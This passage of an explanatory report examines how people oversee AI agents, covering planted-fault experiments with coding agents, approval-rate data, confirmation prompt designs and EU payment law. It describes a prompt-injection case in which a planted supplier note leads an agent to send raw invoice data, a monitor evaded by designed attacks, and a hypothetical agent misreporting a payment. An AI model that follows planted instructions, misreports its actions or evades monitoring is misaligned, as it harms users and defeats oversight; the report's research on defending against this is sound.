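The second experiment also tested whether a longer run of successes makes people more careless, and found no sign of it. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. Students trusted the aid more as its successes accumulated, but they didn't make more errors. An early failure mattered more than the length of the run. Of the 44 students whose aid had been wrong about the first fault, two accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't seen it fail.

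### A coding agent with planted faults

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in an AI agent's work. Before the experiment, they interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

In the experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python had a coding agent write six short functions. Two were correct. Two had a fault that made the built-in tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent fault, meaning the code passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was correct.

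Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which there was a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check.

| How far participants got with a silent fault | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
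| Produced evidence that could expose the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed two more in other ways.) The largest drop is between the first two rows. Many participants reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its own code, neither of which would reveal the missing refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

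Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Success also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% depends a good deal on which faults the researchers chose.

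Seeing the agent fail seemed to help participants fix silent faults, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and two more fixes would have tripled it. Overall, participants did about as well on silent faults they met before a visible failure (39%) as on those they met after one (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive, which seems right.

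The students in Manzey and colleagues' study, by contrast, kept checking for two hours after a single early failure. This may be because hours of training had taught them which readings would confirm each diagnosis. They only had to keep following a routine, while the programmers had to invent a new test for every task.

Neither experiment fully shows whether people stop checking a reliable agent. The coding agent initially got four of its six tasks wrong, so participants had little time to get used to it being right. Some participants also said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more carefully if the stakes were high.

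### What users do over hundreds of sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asks for approval before it acts by default, but users can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

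Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, stopping it partway through about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic takes the two trends together to mean that, with experience, users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong, which it calls "some form of active monitoring."

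The rise in interruptions could also come entirely from greater use of auto-approval. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when they use auto-approval, because stopping the agent is then their only way to object. If 20% of turns are on auto-approval, users interrupt 5% of all turns, and if 40% are, they interrupt 9%. These invented rates reproduce Anthropic's figures without any user becoming more watchful under either setting.

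Nor do more interruptions necessarily mean more objections. A user who approves each step can object by refusing a prompt. If a turn contains three prompts and she has a 7% chance of refusing each one, she will refuse at least one in about 20% of turns, more than twice as often as experienced users interrupt. (Real refusals probably cluster, which would lower that figure.)

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32%. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. People who dislike the product may also leave before their 750th session, so experienced users may differ from beginners in more than experience.

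Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This may mean that a better agent needed less correction. Interventions would also fall if staff were paying less attention, but that wouldn't explain the better results, unless staff were also missing more of the failures. (Claude judged whether each session had succeeded.)

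### Why 93% proves nothing by itself

Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't prove that they approve without reading, because a very careful user or a useless one could have the same rate, depending on how many of the requests were bad. Each row below describes a user who answers 1,000 requests and refuses 70.

| Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Share of bad requests caught |
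|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 100% |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 7 | 63 | 7% |
| 200 | 70 | 0 | 35% |

The user in the third row refuses at random. The user in the last row never refuses a good request but still approves 130 bad ones. Anthropic hasn't said what share of the requests were bad, so nobody can tell which row is closest to the truth. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that you can't tell from a record of acceptances and rejections whether someone reviewed the work or rubber-stamped it.

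The figure also leaves out people who have turned prompts off. If the most tired users do that first, the ones who still answer prompts are more careful than average.

People's own accounts tell us more about why they approve. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers handle permission requests, said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others.

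This isn't necessarily careless. Some actions are harmless, and a developer who will read all the code later may see little point in studying each step. But reading the code won't reveal that a command deleted a file elsewhere or exposed a password. The link with knowing about incidents may exist only because heavy users both hear about more of them and approve more actions.

### Do reviewers relax or does the work improve?

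*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later reviews by the same 400 people on GitHub, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience.

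As reviewers approved more code from agents, they commented less. They didn't seem to be getting more lenient in general, since approvals of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects. Yu and colleagues think habit explains this pattern better than justified trust. They argue that reviewers who had rightly come to trust the agents would approve more but keep inspecting just as closely.

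That argument is weak, because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to change. If the agents' code got better, careful reviewers would approve more of it and comment less. Yu and colleagues did find that approval tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate, and all four main agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of whether the code improved.

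### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues hold that "oversight degrades the overseer." In their account, approval fatigue leads the user to rely on shortcuts, such as whether a plan sounds sensible. She also does less of the work herself, so she gradually loses the knowledge that would help her recognise a bad plan. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to intervene and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the systems.

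Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next agent harder to supervise. They haven't tested this possible mechanism. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's scoring models and found that it neither favored nor discouraged disempowering answers, which gives the mechanism no support.

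One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting is harder. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did adapt somewhat. They fixed 28% of silent faults at first and 51% after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, though practice may explain part of the gain.

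The evidence that using AI erodes skill is also fairly indirect. Much of it concerns people who use AI to write or think rather than to act for them. Mitchell and colleagues cite early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but this does not show that those people would miss an agent's mistake. One interviewee in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said "my coding skills are getting rusty", which is more relevant because checking an agent's code requires coding skill.

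Anthropic's more hopeful reading depends on experienced users knowing when to step in, but in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, experience with agents didn't help people find silent faults. A person watching an agent may notice that it is in the wrong folder, but is less likely to notice a missing refund. People also seem to supervise agents less on the tasks where supervision is hardest. Among Anthropic's business customers more broadly, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, according to Claude's own classification.

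The two readings lead to different predictions, which researchers could test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the user catches them. Researchers could plant harmless errors among the same users' real requests for a year and record how many each user stopped before they took effect. If oversight wears people out, the share caught should fall over time, even for errors that were easy to spot at first. If users are moving to a better method, the share caught should hold steady or rise while they approve fewer steps.

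Such a study would need to assign users at random to either approving each step or monitoring, because people who choose auto-approval may differ in skill or in the work they do. Participants could also do the task without the agent at the start and end of the year, to separate lost skill from lost attention. The study would also have to count the agent's real mistakes, including those nobody noticed at the time, because a fall in interventions could otherwise again reflect either a better agent or less attentive users.

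The results for programmers might not apply to other errands. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test it and compare versions before releasing it. By Claude's estimate, only 0.8% of the agent actions in the company's wider sample were irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer. Someone monitoring a coding agent can usually undo the step that made her stop it, but the tenant can't take back a letter her agent has sent.

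## What must a confirmation prompt show for people to catch a bad action?

The tenant can't take back a letter once her agent has sent it, so a confirmation prompt may be her last chance to stop it. Whether she stops it depends partly on what the prompt shows her. Psychologists studied a similar problem in aircraft cockpits well before language models could send email.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The aircraft's automation could act on an instruction only with the pilot's consent. Every descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse or step in. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially when short of time, and let the automation go ahead.

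Some of the conflicts in Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999) came from instructions that were wrong in themselves, such as one to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In others, the instruction was sound, but the automation did more or less than the pilot expected, or did the job in an odd way. Pilots were particularly bad at catching this second kind of conflict, and they missed it most often when the automation did more than they expected.

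The same thing could happen to the tenant if her agent asks, "Reply to the landlord about the rent?" She would notice the mistake if she had already settled the matter. But if the agent also plans to attach three months of her bank statements, the question is still accurate but doesn't mention them, so she'll probably say yes.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, gives two reasons for the misses. Pilots couldn't predict what the automation would do, so they didn't know what to look for, and the displays didn't make its goals and actions noticeable enough. Pilots did worse if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation, so too much trust in the automation doesn't explain the result.

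Pilots in the earlier survey valued management by consent because it gave them control, but pilots in this experiment often gave uninformed consent. They may even have been more alert than usual during the experiment, since conflicts are presumably much rarer on ordinary flights.

### When every step looks fine

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". An attacker has planted instructions in a note from one supplier, and they lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The bookkeeper has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains data she said must stay inside the company.

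This example comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They call it a cumulative violation, which a person can recognise only by connecting the proposed action with earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the action itself, as when an agent tries to send a file to someone on a forbidden list. Putting the recipient's name in large type can expose a local violation, but it won't help the bookkeeper catch a cumulative one.

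A cumulative violation can happen without an attacker. The tenant might tell her agent not to let the landlord know that she has lost her job. To show that she always pays on time, the agent compiles a payment history from her bank statements, but the document also shows her wages stopping in October. A confirmation prompt that reads "Send payment-history.pdf to your landlord?" would look harmless.

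To detect such cases, Hossain and colleagues built software that records what the agent actually does, without relying on the agent's own account. It also tracks the sources of each file. If the agent writes a file *z* using inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, then

*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₖ),

where *L* stands for everything a file descends from. In other words, a new file inherits all the ancestors of its inputs, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. Before an action with outside effects, the software compares the likely result with the user's restriction and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or, if its records are incomplete, unknown.

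The software has to consider how the agent derived a file as well as where the data came from. Even a proper file of totals comes from the raw invoice rows, because the agent has to add them up.

### Four prompts and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues then tested what people need to see. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each person one of four prompt designs. After two practice rounds, each person approved or refused 12 actions proposed by an agent, six of which broke the user's stated restriction. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and took up to 12 steps.

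| Prompt | What it showed | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | The details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Chronological log | The user's restriction and all earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

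People with the conventional prompt approved more than half of the bad actions. The ledger improved on that prompt by 31 points, with about 22 coming from giving people more facts and about 8 from organising those facts. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate the effect of organising at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The ledger may well be better than the log, but this experiment can't rule out that the two work equally well.

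The log added both the user's restriction and the agent's earlier steps, so the results don't show which of them helped. This matters to designers because repeating the restriction takes one line, while a log of earlier steps may fill a screen. Repeating the restriction may also have helped these volunteers more than it would help most users, because somebody else wrote the scenarios they were judging. A user who typed "totals only" five minutes ago might still remember it.

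People approved 66 of 120 bad actions with the conventional prompt and 29 with the ledger. Approvals of good actions fell only from 110 to 103, so people didn't improve just by refusing everything. But even a small rise in mistaken refusals adds up when most requests are good.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are bad, and people respond at the rates in the experiment.

| | Conventional prompt | Ledger |
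|---|---|---|
| Bad actions approved | 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |
| Good actions refused | About 82 | About 140 |
| Time spent on prompts | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |

For each additional bad action users stop with the ledger, they also mistakenly refuse about 19 more acceptable actions and spend an extra hour and a half. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the bad action would send a client's records to a stranger, but not if it would order the wrong printer paper. The burden on users would be smaller if the agent could explain a refused action and ask again.

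Hossain and colleagues also report a failure when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these bad actions with the log and the same number with the ledger. They suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step explanation might work better. This is plausible, but the ledger's 23% approval rate in these cases is almost the same as its overall rate. The two tied because people did better than usual with the log, which could easily be chance with so few decisions.

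The ledger also seemed to help people judge when they might be wrong, whereas a clearer display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. One possible reason is that the ledger showed what the action would do without ever stating that a requirement had been met, so people had to compare the action with the restriction themselves.

### Applying the design to a letter

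Hossain and colleagues built the ledger on four principles, which are easier to judge when applied to the rent letter.

| Principle | What the tenant would see |
|---|---|
| Repeat the user's restriction in her own words | "Above all I want to stay" |
| Show the exact action that will take place | The full letter, the landlord's address and any attachments |
| State the combined consequence | "This letter says you will move out unless the rent comes down" |
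| Link each claim to its evidence and show any gaps | The sentence containing the threat, highlighted |

When the first and third lines are next to each other, the tenant needs little expertise to spot the problem. She doesn't have to remember her instruction, reread the letter suspiciously or know housing law. The second principle also protects her if the action changes after she approves it, because the software has to check again.

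But the third line is the hardest to produce. In the invoice example, Hossain and colleagues' software can write it from a record of which files the agent used. A record like that doesn't show whether a sentence in a letter amounts to a threat, so another language model would have to read the letter, and it might miss the threat or describe it as "a firm position on the rent".

Even with files, the sentence can be ambiguous. In the invoice example, the ledger entry is "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," which would also be literally true of a good file of totals. To tell whether the file contains raw rows or totals, the reader has to check the linked event, which records that the agent selected the raw rows.

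The volunteers saw only correct statements, but a real monitor would sometimes be wrong. In a separate test without people, the software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 95% of local violations but only 86% of cumulative ones, which are also the hardest for people. When Hossain and colleagues stopped it from comparing actions with the user's restriction, it caught only 38% of the cumulative violations, and its false alarms tripled. General warnings such as "may contain sensitive data" are therefore a poor substitute for the restriction in the user's own words.

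The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. When it did, one agent carried out 6 bad actions in 120 attempts instead of 52, and another carried out 7 instead of 58. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. These results look far better than those of any of the prompts, but the people and the software faced different tests, and both agents ran on small, older models. The software's detection of cumulative violations fell to 75% under attacks designed to evade it and to 64% when records were missing.

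Hossain and colleagues point out that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people who have learned to rely on summaries. They propose testing whether people notice deliberately false ones. Until someone runs that test, the 24.2% is best read as a result for a monitor that makes no mistakes.

### Prompts that people have seen a hundred times

Half of the actions in the experiment were bad, so the volunteers had good reason to read every prompt. A user whose agent proposes one bad action in a hundred will mostly learn that reading the prompts is a waste of time. Hossain and colleagues expect that when bad actions are rare, the main risk will become habituation, which means that people stop noticing something they see repeatedly.

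Security researchers had found much the same with older prompts. As Hossain and colleagues summarise this work, Böhme and Köpsell reported in 2010 that people tend to accept consent boxes that resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012 Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions an app requested during installation. In 2013 Akhawe and Felt studied browser warnings in everyday use and found that a warning's effectiveness depends heavily on its design.

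The last finding is evidence against the claim that people click through everything. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, write that users click through more than 90% of one common type of browser warning without reading it, but a single figure like this hides the differences between designs. Their concern about agents is still reasonable, because they found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent products and note that one request to reorganise code can trigger dozens of prompts.

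Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues looked for designs that resist habituation. In experiments published in 2013 and 2014, they had people answer the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed the text in one field to see who would notice. With an ordinary pop-up, people who had seen it many times were much less likely to notice the change. But repetition didn't have this effect when the design forced people to interact with that field.

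An agent's prompt could use the same idea by making the user type the amount of a payment or pick the recipient from a list. Citigroup's trader clicked "OK" on a prompt that displayed the enormous total, and having to type it might have prevented the error. However, the designer has to know in advance which fact matters. If the bookkeeper had to type "report.csv" before sending the file, she would pay close attention to a name that gave her no useful information. The method suits actions, such as payments, that always go wrong in the same few ways.

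### A confirmation prompt required by law

European law already specifies what a confirmation prompt for an online payment must show. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical rules for strong customer authentication. Customers must prove who they are with at least two of the following: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). The authentication produces a single-use code.

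The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the code works only for that amount and payee. The bank must also protect the information on the screen from tampering.

Suppose the tenant's agent reports a €850 payment to the landlord but submits one for €8,500. Her bank's prompt should show €8,500. If she approves €850 and the agent then tries to change the amount, the code will fail. This is Hossain and colleagues' second principle written into law, and it works even if the agent misreports the payment, because the bank controls both the prompt and the payment. She still has to read the bank's prompt and not just the agent's message.

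The rule is less demanding when a customer approves many payments at once. The code must then cover the total and every payee, but the payer may not see each name. According to the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, an answer from the European Banking Authority, the payer should be able to check the list "should the payer wish to do so". A business owner who approves 200 salaries may therefore see only a total, and a false employee could be one of the names on a list that nobody opens. (The rules also allow banks to skip the check for some payments, including small ones and those to payees on a list the customer has approved.)

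An amount and a name also don't show why the money is due. If a fraudster sends a convincing invoice for a new boiler, the prompt will show the amount and account the customer intends to pay, even though the account is the fraudster's. A further check helps when the name doesn't match the account. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the two before sending a transfer in euros, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

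The law also covers companies that start payments from a customer's bank account at the customer's request, which is close to what a shopping agent does. The EU's current payments directive, published on EUR-Lex, requires such a company to identify itself to the bank each time and bars it from holding the customer's money or changing the amount or payee. It's less clear how these rules apply to a general-purpose agent that logs in with its user's password. The directive requires customers to take reasonable steps to keep their passwords safe, so a bank might argue that giving one to an agent was grossly negligent.

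### Who pays after the user clicks "approve"

Approving a payment also changes who is likely to bear the loss if it goes wrong. Under the directive, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it. If somebody else made the payment without that consent, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to cover up to €50 of the loss if a card or other means of payment was lost, stolen or misused, and all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A payer who did consent has no general right to a refund and usually can't cancel the payment once the bank has received the order.

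The EU Court of Justice's October press release *Payment services* (2026) describes a woman in Poland who was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details there, and the fraudster used them to transfer about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The court ruled that the bank must refund an unauthorised payment first, and can reclaim the money later if it proves gross negligence.

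If the same fraudster had persuaded her to approve the €700 payment herself when the bank prompted her, it would probably have counted as authorised. This ruling then wouldn't have helped her, even though she would have lost the same amount through a similar deception.

A more exact prompt can sometimes weaken the customer's position. When a shop or hotel takes a payment from a customer's card, the directive gives the customer eight weeks to ask for a refund if the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. Suppose an agent books a hotel with its user's card and the bill comes to €900, when she could reasonably have expected about €300. She may have a claim to this refund if she never approved an exact sum, but not if she clicked "approve" on a prompt that showed €900. Losing the claim seems fair if she read the prompt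 and understood the charge, but less fair if it was the thirtieth prompt that day.

Customers lose large sums to fraudulent payments they approved. The European Central Bank and European Banking Authority (2025) reported €2.2 billion in fraud losses on bank transfers across the European Economic Area in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of those losses. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) links this high share to scams in which customers had technically authorised the payment.

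These figures don't show that the prompts are useless. The EBA says that strong authentication has helped against fraud, but that criminals now also target payments exempt from it or manipulate customers into approving fraudulent ones. Because the prompts make it harder for thieves to pay without the customer, thieves have a reason to trick the customer into paying. The 85% is a share of losses, so it would rise if banks stopped more of the other kinds of fraud, even if customers lost no more than before.

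A European Parliament committee approved a new payments regulation on 1 December 2026, and The Portugal Brief reports that Parliament has listed the final vote for 14 December. The regulation would make banks refund customers in full when a fraudster posing as their bank tricked them into paying, unless the bank has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. Customers would have to tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. Payments to someone posing as a relative, a courier or an investment adviser would still count as authorised.

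The new rules would also put more weight on what the bank did by linking refunds to whether it monitored payments properly, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Berryman (2026) writes in *The monitoring you have to prove* that proof that a customer passed a security check wouldn't be enough by itself. A card issuer that couldn't show its monitoring had run would have to refund the payment. Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so customers are unlikely to benefit before late 2028.

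None of these refund rules were written for an agent that makes a mistake. If the tenant's agent books the wrong flight and she approves the payment, the bank has done its job and there is no fraudster. She would have to complain to the airline or the agent's maker, and either could answer that she had approved the booking. She would be in much the same "double bind" that Olson described for pilots, because the prompt would make her responsible for the flight without having helped her notice the mistake.

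Payment law offers a partial remedy. When a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank has to prove that the system authenticated and recorded it correctly, and a record that somebody used the card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised it. A similar rule could require an agent's maker to keep a copy of each prompt as the user saw it. If the log shows only that the tenant pressed "approve" at 6:04, nobody can tell afterwards whether the prompt mentioned moving out.

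## When should an agent ask, and what should it be free to do?

The most detailed prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested took people about half a minute to answer, and they still approved a quarter of the bad actions. An agent that manages someone's mail, calendar and shopping may take hundreds of actions a month. Its user will spend hours answering if it asks about all of them, but she will have no veto if it never asks.

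### A rule for asking

A prompt helps only if the action is wrong and the user notices. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *c* the chance that she catches a wrong action, and *L* the loss if it goes ahead. Asking then saves her *pcL* on average. It costs her *t*, the value of the time the prompt takes. She may also refuse an action that was fine, which happens to good actions with chance *r* and costs her *G* each time, perhaps because she has to explain what she wants again. The agent should therefore ask when

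*pcL* > *t* + (1 − *p*)*rG*.

Calculations like this are older than today's agents. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Horvitz that used expected utility to decide when software should step in with a service.

A large possible loss doesn't by itself justify a prompt. If the user can't tell a good action from a bad one, *c* is zero and asking achieves nothing. Few tenants can judge a clause about ending a lease early, so a prompt about one mainly makes the tenant responsible for it. The agent should not act on that clause until someone who understands it has reviewed it. In other cases a designer can make *L* smaller. An agent that moves old emails to the trash needs to ask less often than one that deletes them permanently.

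Hossain and colleagues' experiment gives figures for how often users catch wrong actions, how often they refuse correct ones, and how long checking takes. A hypothetical agent takes 200 actions a month. Four are wrong, and three of those are among the 20 riskiest.

| What the agent asks about | User's time | Wrong actions let through | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 4 | None |
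| All 200, with the conventional prompt | 54 minutes | 2.2 | 16 |
| All 200, with the ledger | 111 minutes | 1.0 | 28 |
| The 20 riskiest, with the conventional prompt | 5 minutes | 2.7 | 1 |
| The 20 riskiest, with the ledger | 11 minutes | 1.7 | 2 |

Asking about 20 actions with the ledger does better in every column than asking about all 200 with the conventional prompt. Using the ledger for all 200 would stop less than one more wrong action a month, but it would take another 100 minutes of the user's time and lead to about 25 more mistaken refusals.

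The result depends on the agent picking the right 20 actions. If only two of the four wrong actions are among them, 2.5 wrong actions get through, which is worse than putting the conventional prompt on everything. If the agent picks the 20 at random, 3.7 get through.

The rule also shows how much a mistake must cost in each group before asking is worthwhile. Say the user values her time at 30 cents a minute and a mistaken refusal costs her a dollar. With the ledger, it's worth asking about any of the 20 riskiest actions if a mistake would cost more than about $2.50. For the other 180, only one of which is wrong, the threshold is about $73. The agent should therefore still ask before sending a letter that could lose her the flat, even if nearly all its letters are good.

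Real catch rates are probably lower than the ones in the table, because half of the requests in the experiment were bad. If both prompts caught half as many wrong actions, 2.9 would get through with the ledger on the riskiest 20 and 3.1 with the conventional prompt on all 200, so the ledger's advantage would nearly disappear. The ledger's catch rate might fall less, though, because three of the riskiest 20 requests are wrong, compared with one in 50 overall, and users who occasionally find a mistake have more reason to keep reading.

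The rule treats each prompt separately, but answering one may make a person worse at answering the next. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of prompts, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further prompt until it reaches 20%. If the limit is 25 prompts, the reviewer's catch rate is 60% by the 45th. Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them dangerous or doubtful. When the reviewer was asked about all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer was asked about only 64% of the actions.

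No real reviewer took part, and Turan points out that the result follows directly from the assumption about fatigue. This shows that asking more often can be less safe if people tire in this way, but it isn't evidence that they do. Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. So there may be no list of the 20 riskiest actions that suits everyone, and a user who worries more about privacy than money needs a different list from one who doesn't.

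### Where to put checks in a long task

In a task with many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents that asked for confirmation only at the end. People usually looked at the result, searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end.

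The researchers turned this sequence into a model that chooses when to check. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [diagnose + correct + redo + *V*(*m* − 1)].

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. "Confirm" is the time she takes to check the work at step *j*. If there is no error, she carries on, and *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *j*. If the first error is at step *m*, she has to inspect the steps up to *m* and explain the correction, and then the agent has to redo steps *m* to *j*. After that, she can rely only on the work up to step *m* − 1. The software works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks with the lowest total expected time.

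For example, take a ten-step task with 20 seconds per step and an error in step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes three minutes. If she also checks after step 3, the agent has to redo only two steps, which takes 40 seconds. When the error is in step 10, the earlier check saves almost no time.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people, using simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with checks where the model placed them, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. The model's checks made tasks about 29% shorter when the error came early and 2% shorter when it came in the middle, but 4.5% longer when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checks along the way.

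The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Each person did six trials with an error and one without, and the main comparison appears to use only the six with errors. When an agent makes no mistake, extra checks only add time. The researchers also assumed that agents get 87.5% to 93% of steps right, so only about a third of tasks would finish without an error. At 99% per step, a ten-step task would finish without an error 90% of the time, and fewer checks would save more time than they take.

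A bigger limitation is that the model minimises time rather than harm. An email to the wrong person counts only as the seconds it takes to write a new one. The model also assumes people recognise an error whenever they check, but the first eight people failed to identify an error in five of their 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest including money, distress and risk in what the model minimises, and requiring a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent seems.

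That suggests using both methods. A time-saving schedule suits steps the agent can redo, such as searching for similar flats, while *pcL* should be used for steps it can't redo. The tenant would then get one question early on, about what she wants from the landlord, and another just before the letter goes out.

### Ways to ask less often

Designers have several alternatives to a prompt for each action. Each needs something different from the user.

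| Arrangement | What the user has to do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| She approves a plan | Judge the plan before the work starts | The plan omits the harmful detail, or the agent departs from it |
| She gives standing permission with limits | Work out in advance what could go wrong | A bad action fits within the limits |
| The agent waits before acting | See the notice and spot the mistake in time | She is asleep or busy |
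| The agent acts and reports | Read the report and repair any damage | The damage is permanent, or the report is wrong |
| A second model approves actions | Say clearly what she wants and check the approver's rules | The model misreads what she agreed to |

Asking a user to approve a plan is most useful for catching misunderstandings. Zhou and colleagues argue that early errors often come from poorly communicated goals, which a user can correct before the agent acts. Questions may help even more. Wang and colleagues cite research in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%. If the agent asks the tenant, "Would you pay the full 12% if the alternative was moving out?", she can supply a fact it lacks, whereas if it only asks her to approve the finished letter, she has to notice for herself that the fact is missing.

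But she might approve a plan to "compare local rents, ask for a smaller increase and send the letter" without knowing that the letter, which the agent hasn't written yet, will contain a threat. Her approval can reasonably cover the research and the draft, but it's a poor substitute for seeing the letter.

### Standing permissions that stay narrow

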